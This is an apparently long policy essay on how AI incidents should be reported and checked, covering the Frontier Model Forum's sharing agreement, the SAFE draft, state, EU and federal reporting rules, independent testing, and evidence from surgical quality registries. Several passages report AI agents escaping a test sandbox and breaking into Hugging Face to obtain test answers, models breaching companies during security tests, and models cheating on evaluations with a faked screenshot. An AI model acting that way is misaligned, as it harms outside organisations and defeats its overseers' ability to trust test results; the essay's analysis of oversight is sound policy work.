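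Google's breaches offered a better opportunity for a private warning. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google kept quiet about them for months. If Google knew by early June, it could have alerted the other developers well before OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic could have begun its search sooner. The best practical argument for a confidential channel is that a company that doesn't want to admit a breach publicly might still admit it to five other companies. However, a call to Irregular might have achieved most of the same benefit, because Irregular could have closed the connection for all its clients at once. A registry that excluded testing firms would have left out Irregular, the organisation best able to act.

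### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All four developers already had a confidential channel, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year on its scope and legal protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may share:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model that undermine its safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the material a model learns from.
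- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who is behind an attack and how to recognise it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary, and recipients may use the information only for the safety and security purposes on a list that the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026. One of these purposes is informing safety evaluations, including automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

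The breaches only partly fit these categories. A model's ability to break into companies is a capability of concern, but the most useful fact for other developers was that a testing firm had left its environment open to the internet. This is a weakness in the test rather than the model, and none of the Forum's published examples resembles it.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* on the first year of its information-sharing agreement says that members have "successfully shared" information in the agreed categories, from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with frontier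 developers outside its membership. By May, it credited the shared information with concrete improvements across member firms.

These are the Forum's own claims, and they are hard to check. Neither document gives the number of items shared, identifies a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or shows whether all six members contributed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. Confidentiality explains only part of the missing information, because the Forum could publish the yearly number of warnings, the share that led to a repair and the typical time from warning to repair without naming a company or describing a flaw.

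The agreement was in force throughout the breaches, yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search. A private message may also have gone out through the Forum's channel, so this doesn't show that the channel went unused. But if the Forum wants to show that its channel works, the summer of 2026 is the obvious period to report on.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A newer proposal would cover incidents in much more detail. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched in July, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. The coalition has more than 120 members, but Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at launch. Amazon, which belongs to the Forum, joined soon afterwards, according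 to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft proposal that invites AI developers, businesses that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control. Members would report when an AI system enters an outside system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't be there. They would also report certain near misses.

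The draft gives members a series of deadlines, including one for customers that Cybersecurity Dive reports.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
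| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Anthropic came close to this timetable without belonging to the Alliance. It found its three incidents on a Friday, notified the organisations on the Monday, and published on the Thursday, the fourth business day. If Google had been a member and had known about its May breaches as they happened, its confidential report would have been due by 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

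Members would also have to preserve the instructions the agent received, a step-by-step record of what it did, the tools it used, and the permissions and credentials it held. An investigator could then check whether the agent stayed within its permissions instead of relying on the company's summary. The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A model's belief that it was in a simulation might explain a breach, but the member would still have to report it. In all four incidents, Anthropic's prompts had told its models that they were in a simulation. SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend controls against them.

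The draft has no safe harbour, which is at odds with the argument that people report more when they are not punished, especially as the draft also calls for detailed evidence and, in many cases, a public report within a month. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The Alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of exchanging information about threats. But companies in that industry mostly share what attackers have done to them, while under SAFE a company would be asked to report what its own agent had done to somebody else.

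SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. The Alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### Aviation and anaesthesia

SAFE's sponsors present it as a version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and close calls in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates flying, but NASA runs the reporting system as a neutral third party. TinyFish, a critic of SAFE's design, says the system has collected more than a million reports and attributes this to three protections: NASA holds the data, reporters have immunity from enforcement action, and NASA removes their identities before reports enter the database.

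Advocates use the example to show that large numbers of people will admit mistakes if it is safe to do so. It supports that point fairly well, but it doesn't show by itself that the reports made flying safer, and without a denominator, even a million reports can't be used to calculate how often mistakes happen. The reporters would also be different under SAFE. A pilot can file a report to protect a licence without the airline's agreement, whereas SAFE would rely on companies, which have lawyers, customers and shareholders to consider before they admit anything.

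*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the aviation model. It proposes a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST because NIST sets standards and doesn't enforce rules. Contributors could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and employees would be protected from retaliation. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. The paper estimates the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. But the plan stops short of immunity, since staff could pass serious reports to other government agencies, with only a recommendation to minimise retribution.

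The comparison with anaesthesia comes from insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the Closed Claims Project with using pooled malpractice claims, which insurers had settled or otherwise closed, to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to obtain. The paper calls for insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents and for NIST to run an anonymous one like aviation's.

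This example is meant to show that rare disasters can be understood when somebody collects them from many places, even if each hospital or insurer has seen only a few. Using closed claims also avoids much of the fear of reporting, because the legal dispute is over. However, closed claims lack a denominator, as aviation reports do, and they leave out patients who never made a claim. Trout and colleagues claim only that the project helped, and other improvements in anaesthesia may also have contributed.

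The delay before a claim closes would be a bigger problem for AI. By one estimate, the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. A claim that took two years to close would concern agents from six doublings ago, which could complete tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as current agents can. Near-miss reports would reach other developers sooner, but companies would have to submit them while they could still be sued.

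### Incidents and evaluation results

Most of this argument supports pooling incident reports, with little bearing on evaluation results. Serious incidents are rare but test results are plentiful, and a developer with 141,006 runs of its own doesn't need a rival's runs to learn how often its model succeeds. The near-miss argument doesn't help either, because a safety evaluation is already meant to find problems before they cause harm. Protection from punishment might make developers more candid about poor results, but they may worry more about showing competitors what their models can do.

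The claim that problems recur across companies applies best to AI. If one developer's model is good at breaking into computer systems, others can expect the same of theirs before long and prepare for it. But this warning requires only one well-described result, sent quickly, rather than a database of everyone's scores. Developers can already share such a result under the Forum's category for capabilities of concern.

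Trout and colleagues have a separate reason for collecting scores. They recommend that insurers use evaluation results as a partial substitute for records of past losses when setting prices, because those records go out of date so fast. Unlike a developer that only wants a warning, an insurer would need to compare the results across companies.

Shared incidents can improve evaluations more directly, by supplying tests that nobody had thought of. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not predict misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. After the breaches it built several new tests, some based on its own incidents and one on parts of OpenAI's. In a re-creation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful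 action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

Anthropic had to rely on OpenAI's disclosure to recreate OpenAI's incident, and a full confidential record would probably have allowed a closer match. Anthropic has released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can build on its analysis. Another developer could use that transcript to test its own models and fix what it found, without sending anyone a score.

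## The case for outside reporting and independent testing

In the Frontier Model Forum's channel, each company decides which events to share, and nobody outside the membership checks its account. Some critics would legally require companies to report serious incidents to the government. Others worry more about accuracy, and think a company's report about itself is worth little until outsiders with access to its models and logs have tested it.

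The argument for requiring developers to report incidents starts with how little governments know. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers understand their technology and its risks far better than officials do, and may prefer not to disclose the worst events. Google's months of silence about its own breaches give this some support.

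### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, only if somebody gets hurt.

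The remaining category requires no injury, but a developer has to report under it only if three conditions are all met. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Hugging Face breach was the first prominent case in which this definition was hard to apply. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software, with a set of practice tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and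 Llerena set aside the three categories that depend on harm and check the conditions of the fourth.

The agents tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers after getting past its restrictions. This looks deceptive, but the public accounts don't show whether they hid anything or simply used every means available. Most people would call it deception if an agent deleted the record of its theft, but they might not if it left the theft visible in its logs.

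The breach happened during an evaluation, but the exception for tests covers only behaviour that the evaluation was meant to draw out. OpenAI wanted to see hacking inside a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably falls outside the exception.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in model capabilities, and this breach falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

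When a law requires a report only if several conditions all hold, the chance that it applies can be lower than the chance of any one condition. If a lawyer put the chances of three conditions at 60%, 80% and 25%, and treated them as independent, the chance that the law required a report would be 12%. California officials later judged that the breach fell below the threshold.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition gets the order of events wrong. Officials would need a report to help them work out whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk has grown, but under the state laws, the company owes a report only after it has answered those questions. Even then, it has to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

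### Widening the duty

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safety or security measures. Any case of deception or loss of control would have to be reported, but other incidents could qualify too. They also want the laws to cover models that the public can't use, because the agents behind the breach included an unreleased model running with fewer safeguards than any product.

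Their list of what a report should contain would help other developers as well as officials. It includes how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice the breach, and whether anything similar had happened before. They would give agencies the power to update the list and investigate when a company's answers are inadequate.

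Wider reporting duties place a heavier burden on companies, and Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit it. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice and follow it with a full report later. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, which the non-profit evaluator METR favours because deadlines tied to product launches encourage hurried assessments. Companies could also combine and anonymise some reports. However, a poorly designed duty could discourage careful assessment. If a company must report only what its risk assessments uncover, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the easiest way to comply is to look less carefully.

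"Unexpected" is hard to define in law. Many of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September must have surprised somebody, and an agency that received them all could easily miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena propose letting officials narrow the categories as they learn which events matter, but that requires staff who can recognize those events.

### European and federal rules

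Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to make a first report. That category fits the Hugging Face breach much better than anything in the state laws, and OpenAI did notify the EU.

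The Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think it covers pre-release testing, which would also put most of the year's known breaches outside the Act.

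The United States has no equivalent federal law. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June, but Congress has not enacted it. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single Republican sponsor and a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report certain behaviour and capabilities in models that the Commerce Department had designated as a significant risk. They would have to report signs that a model was trying to escape oversight, deceive its evaluators or gain unauthorised access to a system, even if no one had been hurt. They would also have to report a model's ability to speed up serious cyberattacks, the development of biological weapons or, in some circumstances, AI research.

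The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the test alone produced it, the model was not in live use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in live use. OpenAI would have struggled to use this exemption for the Hugging Face breach, because its test was not designed to produce an escape.

The protections are unusually strong for a mandatory scheme. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a case against the company that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate or take enforcement action against that company, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a risk to public safety. A person who learned the facts elsewhere could still sue, which matters because victims often publish their own accounts. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI did. A company that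 failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million a day.

Moran's bill would try to combine learning with accountability, a combination Wei and Heim found to be rare. It would make reports compulsory but give those who file them much of the protection usually associated with voluntary schemes. If this worked, supporters of confidential sharing could no longer argue that candour requires a voluntary system. But Commerce Department officials who learned of a bad practice from a report couldn't use that report to regulate the company responsible.

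In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report any loss of control of a model, even if it does no damage. Under the analysis's interpretation, this duty covers every escape from a sandbox. However, a report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. The July version gave officials no power to demand documents or testimony, and it would have overridden the reporting rules of all three states.

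Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reported in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the bill was one of three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law or would override stronger state laws.

### Why outsiders want to run the tests themselves

Mandatory reports still come from the company, and the Canary Institute's analysis gives a good reason to worry about this. If every escape from a sandbox requires a report, a developer can reduce its reports by making a model that doesn't try to escape or, perhaps without meaning to, by training one to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases, and a confidential registry built on them would show the same apparent improvement. Outside testers have some chance of telling the two models apart if they can put them in situations that the developer never used in training.

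METR's work shows why someone needs to check how a model got its test score. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, METR asked a model to update a web application, and the model instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. A tester who looked only at the screenshot might have recorded a success.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach, and that its executives had called for faster testing. Employees who lose an internal argument can't easily correct the company's record. The FRONTIER Act would have let them report an incident confidentially to the government, but the July version did not protect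 their jobs if they did.

AI testers could go further than the auditors who check heart surgery records against patients' charts. A tester can run the same model on the same task a hundred times and then change the task, while nobody can repeat a heart operation on the same patient to see whether the result would differ.

Independent testing depends on what the testers can see. A tester who had only OpenAI's public products could not have examined the unreleased model that took part in the breach, or seen how either model behaved with its filters off. An outsider would also need the agents' instructions and logs to reconstruct what happened. In the United States, such access has so far depended on agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft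 and xAI to test powerful models.

Outside testing can be as closed to the public as a confidential registry. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* criticises a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release because the White House shared its details only with the companies taking part. When a model passes such a review, the public cannot know what the reviewers looked for.

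A stronger objection is that independent testers, though less tempted to hide a bad result, can still set up a network badly. In 2026, models took unauthorised actions in tests run by both Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. If each developer used several testers, there would be more test environments that could be set up incorrectly, so testers need to report their own incidents too.

Outside testers also need to remain independent. Developers choose and pay firms such as Irregular, and a firm that wants another contract may be reluctant to embarrass its client. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required annual audits of large developers and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the audit industry was still independent of the companies it checks.

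Even good testing before release will miss some problems, because people will use a model in ways no tester thought of. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who calls such testing important but insufficient and wants lawmakers to combine it with reporting of harmful events.

### Self-regulation in the autumn of 2026

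The leading developers accept much of the case for common rules and outside checks, but want to organise them without a regulator. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most powerful systems before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money for skilled staff and computing power. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

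The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the body would set standards for testing and incident reporting, support third-party tests before a model's release, specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and certify outside auditors.

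The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some tests, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 but do not appear to have done so yet.

The AI companies modeled their proposed authority on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. FINRA operates under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or expel them. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order to establish it stalled. Stan notes that the plan does not yet specify any enforcement powers. Without federal oversight or the power to impose penalties, the authority would have little in common with FINRA beyond its industry funding.

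Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments, though it might add them later if their models passed a threshold. That would leave out a company whose model broke into an outside system in 2026. Smaller rivals are also worried. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. A rule requiring an expensive test before every release would be much easier for Google to meet than for a start-up.

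The White House commitment of 29 September covers Meta but is less demanding. Its six signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, and to undergo independent audits. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on these controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it.

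Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as a positive step that leaves questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented it as a start. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

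The audits would provide a check that the Forum's channel lacks if the auditors can read the logs and report their findings to someone other than the company's management. Auditors allowed to read only the company's own summaries would add little. The published accounts of the commitment don't make clear which arrangement the companies have agreed to.

### What a regulator's file leaves out

Supporters of confidential sharing reply that a duty to report serious incidents will leave out most of what developers could learn from. The table compares how the rules would probably treat the Hugging Face breach and a case in which someone mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, but no model used the connection.

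| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Open connection that no model used |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Probably no report | No report |
| EU code of practice | Probably a report within five days | No report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Probably a report within seven days | Only if a serious breach was likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Probably a report within 72 hours | No report |

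The open connection is the more useful warning, because other companies can check for it in an afternoon. Moran's bill comes closest to covering it, but applies only to dangerous events that were avoided for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. A company would not have to report an event that a safeguard prevented. That makes sense for an official looking for failures, but an engineer at another company would also like to know which safeguards work.

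A report made to the government may never reach other developers. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with other agencies and require it to inform ten leaders of Congress about certain ones, but it doesn't mention telling other developers. Officials could perhaps warn them under the general power to prevent a risk, but they wouldn't have to. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with authorities in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but this too keeps the information among governments. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict sharing even further, so a report might stay with an Illinois agency that can do little with it. They want governments to pass warnings on to vulnerable companies.

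This reply is persuasive about where reports go but weaker on near misses, since the Forum's members aren't obliged to tell each other about an open connection either. Neither system would have caught Anthropic's January breach in time, because the company itself had missed it. An outside tester with access to the logs might have found it sooner.

### Combining a duty with a voluntary channel

The two approaches are compatible if each handles different information. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing and incident reporting as channels that can reinforce each other. American aviation has both NASA's confidential system and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can compel people to hand over evidence.

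An equivalent for AI might require a company to send the government a short notice within a few days whenever one of its models entered an outside system without permission. The company would send the full technical account to the registry's coordinating centre, along with reports of near misses that the law did not cover. Outside auditors would then compare a sample of both with the company's logs. A company would have less reason to keep a serious incident from the registry if it had to tell the government anyway.

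It is hard to decide where the duty should stop. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to cover unexpected events would bring many near misses under the law, which the Forum fears would discourage sharing. A narrow duty based on plain facts, such as whether a model entered somebody else's system, would leave more incidents to voluntary sharing. The company also would not have to decide whether its model had been deceptive.

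Outside reporting and independent testing would both need to outlast the officials who set them up. The Canary Institute's analysis cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the United States created in 2022 to investigate major computer breaches the way aviation authorities investigate crashes. In 2024 the board completed a well-regarded investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. But it was established by executive order and could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it while it was investigating another breach.

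## Did the collaboratives cause better outcomes?

Some of the confidence behind proposals to pool AI incidents comes from medicine, where surgeons credit collaboratives with saving lives. Death rates fell in hospitals that joined collaboratives, but they also fell in hospitals that didn't, and many of the studies that report a benefit never compared the two. The studies that did suggest that a registry's reports have little effect by themselves. Collaboratives that also train hospitals and run joint projects probably prevent some complications, but it is much less clear that they prevent deaths.

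### Northern New England and the state next door

The founding study, *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality*, covers 15,095 consecutive bypass patients between July 1987 and July 1993. The region's 23 heart surgeons operated on 6,488 of them after the programme of feedback, training and visits in 1990 and 1991. In this later group, 74 fewer patients died than the surgeons' risk model predicted, a 24% reduction that implies about 308 predicted deaths and 234 actual deaths. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide (P = .001).

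O'Connor and his colleagues included every heart surgeon in three states and all their patients, so they couldn't leave out the failures. The timing also fits a causal effect. Iribarne and colleagues report that deaths began to fall within six months and were down 24% within nine months, with no change in how sick the patients were.

But the study had no comparison group. The risk model predicted how many patients would have died at the earlier standard of care, so the calculation counts every later improvement as an effect of the programme, including those that were reaching every American hospital.

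*Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) looked for such improvements in Massachusetts, which borders two of the three states and had no statewide reporting of surgical results. At its 12 heart surgery hospitals, the share of bypass patients who died fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994, a drop of 30%, or 42% after adjusting for patients' risk. Deaths among Medicare patients followed similar trends in Massachusetts, northern New England, New York and the country as a whole.

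A secular trend is an improvement that happens everywhere, with or without the programme under study. It makes almost any programme look good. If deaths are falling by 5% a year nationally, a hospital that follows the national trend will have a death rate about 23% lower five years after joining a registry, even if nobody there reads the registry's reports.

Massachusetts is an imperfect comparison. Ghali and colleagues used administrative records, and if hospitals became more thorough about listing patients' illnesses, risk adjustment would exaggerate the improvement. That might explain why the adjusted fall is larger than the raw one, but the raw fall is large enough to support the same conclusion. Massachusetts surgeons had also received the federal letters about their death rates, and they could have copied surgeons in northern New England. Copying probably explains little of the fall,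 because the northern New England group didn't publish the programme's results until 1996, two years after the Massachusetts figures end.

The group's longer record has the same problem. Iribarne and colleagues reviewed 67,942 bypass operations from 1987 to 2017. Deaths in hospital fell from 3.4% in the years up to 1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, although the patients' predicted risk rose. Severe heart failure after surgery, which the group had specifically targeted, fell from 9.1% to 4.7%, and returns to the operating room for bleeding fell from 5.2% to 1.7%. Strokes and pneumonia hardly changed. The large improvement in a complication the group worked on, with little change in some others, is mild evidence that the work mattered.

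However, in 2017, after 30 years of meetings and visits, the region's death rate for the operation was the same as the national rate, 1.8%. Perhaps the programme made no lasting difference, or perhaps northern New England improved early and the rest of the country caught up, partly by using its methods. The review doesn't show which explanation is right, because all the hospitals in it were members.

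### What hospitals gained by joining NSQIP

NSQIP, the general surgery programme, allows a better test because the hundreds of hospitals that joined can be compared with the thousands that did not. Early evaluations covered only hospitals in the programme.

*Does surgical quality improve in the American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* (Hall, Hamilton and colleagues, 2009) followed 118 member hospitals from 2006 to 2007. The ratio of observed to expected deaths improved at 66% of them, and the ratio for complications improved at 82%. Hall and colleagues estimated that 183 hospitals had avoided about 9,600 complications in 2007, or about 52 per hospital, and that the true total might be five to ten times higher because the program samples only some operations.

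Hospitals with the worst initial results improved most. The correlation between a hospital's starting ratio and its improvement was 0.83 for deaths and 0.65 for complications. Luck produces the same pattern through regression to the mean, so these correlations don't show that the reports helped the hospitals that most needed help. A hospital with 12 deaths against 9 expected has often just had an unlucky year, and its next year will probably be closer to average whatever it does. If all hospitals were equally good and their ratios varied only by luck, independently each year and with the same spread, the correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is between the two reported figures.

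A general trend toward better outcomes could explain why most hospitals improved. So could more thorough recording of patients' illnesses, since Hall and colleagues acknowledge that changes in patients' risk contributed a good deal to the effect. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it, because lucky hospitals should get worse about as often as unlucky ones improve.

In a longer follow-up, *Improved surgical outcomes for ACS NSQIP hospitals over time*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2016) used data from 2006 to 2013 to estimate that hospitals with at least three years in the programme reduced deaths by 0.8% a year and complications by 3.1% a year. Again, they had no non-member hospitals for comparison.

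In February 2015, *JAMA* published two studies that compared hospitals in NSQIP with hospitals outside it. Nicholas Osborne of the University of Michigan led the larger one, *Association of hospital participation in a quality reporting program with surgical outcomes*. It used Medicare records for 1,226,479 patients at 263 hospitals that joined NSQIP and 526 similar hospitals that did not. According to The Hospitalist's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements*, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 4.6% to 4.2% at the member hospitals over the study period and from 4.9% to 4.6% at the others.

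Both studies used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the members:

(4.2 − 4.6) − (4.6 − 4.9) = −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 percentage points

In a before-and-after study, NSQIP would appear to have prevented four deaths per thousand patients. Subtracting the improvement at non-member hospitals reduces the figure to one per thousand, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This method assumes that members and non-members would have improved at the same pace without the programme. Osborne's team tried to make that assumption plausible by matching each member with two similar non-members and adjusting for patients' risk and earlier trends.

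The second study, *Association of Hospital Participation in a Surgical Outcomes Monitoring Program* (Etzioni, Wasif and colleagues, 2015), covers 345,357 planned admissions at 113 academic hospitals between 2009 and 2013. The table shows both studies' adjusted results with 95% confidence intervals. A figure below 1 favours NSQIP.

| Outcome | Osborne: relative risk three years after joining | Etzioni: odds ratio for members over time |
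|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) |
| Serious complications | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) | 0.98 (0.94–1.03) |
| Any complication | Not reported | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) |
| Another operation | 0.97 (0.77–1.16) | Not reported |
| Readmission | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | Not reported |

Each study could detect an effect that the other might miss. Etzioni and colleagues excluded a hospital's patients from the day it joined or left NSQIP, so they tested whether established members kept improving faster than non-members, and would have missed a one-time improvement on joining. Osborne's team tracked hospitals from before they joined until after, and found no clear improvement at that point.

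Neither study rules out a small benefit. Osborne's interval for deaths extends to an 11% reduction, and the 0.8% a year that Cohen and colleagues found would amount to about 2.4% over three years. The interval for serious complications comes closest to showing a gain. Any benefit from joining was probably small compared with the improvement that was happening anyway.

The American College of Surgeons, which runs NSQIP, objected that both studies relied on insurance claims, which record complications poorly. Clifford Ko, who directed the College's quality research and co-wrote both favourable evaluations, called it "irresponsible" to judge the programme with such data. The objection is reasonable for complications, since a claim may omit a wound infection that developed after the patient went home. Random errors of that kind would also make a real difference look smaller. They matter much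 less for deaths, which are hard to miscode, and the studies found no clear improvement in deaths either.

The College also pointed out that hospitals usually tackle one complication at a time. If one hospital halves its wound infections while another works on blood clots, a measure that combines every complication will change only slightly at each hospital. This could explain a small measured effect, but not the absence of one across so many hospitals and several years.

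Donald Berwick, whose methods the northern New England surgeons had learned in 1990, wrote the editorial that accompanied the two studies. He thought the most likely explanation was that information about results is "necessary but not sufficient". Osborne's team suggested that hospitals had either done nothing about their reports or tried remedies that didn't work. Illinois hospitals had described a shortage of training and staff, which fits this suggestion.

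### Whether working together adds anything

If hospitals fail to act on reports, a collaborative that helps them act should do better than NSQIP alone. *Accelerating the pace of surgical quality improvement* (2010), an early test of this idea, compares 16 hospitals in the Michigan Surgical Quality Collaborative with 126 NSQIP hospitals outside the state. Both groups collected the same data and received the same kind of report, but the Michigan hospitals also met every quarter to discuss their results and share good practice.

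In Michigan, the complication rate fell from 10.7% of operations on 35,422 patients to 9.7%. Elsewhere it stayed at 12.4%. Death rates did not fall in either group.

This is better evidence than a before-and-after study because both groups had the registry, so the registry can't explain the difference. But the study covers only one collaborative. All 16 hospitals were in Michigan and the same insurer supported their work, so anything else that was changing in the state at the time would look like an effect of the meetings.

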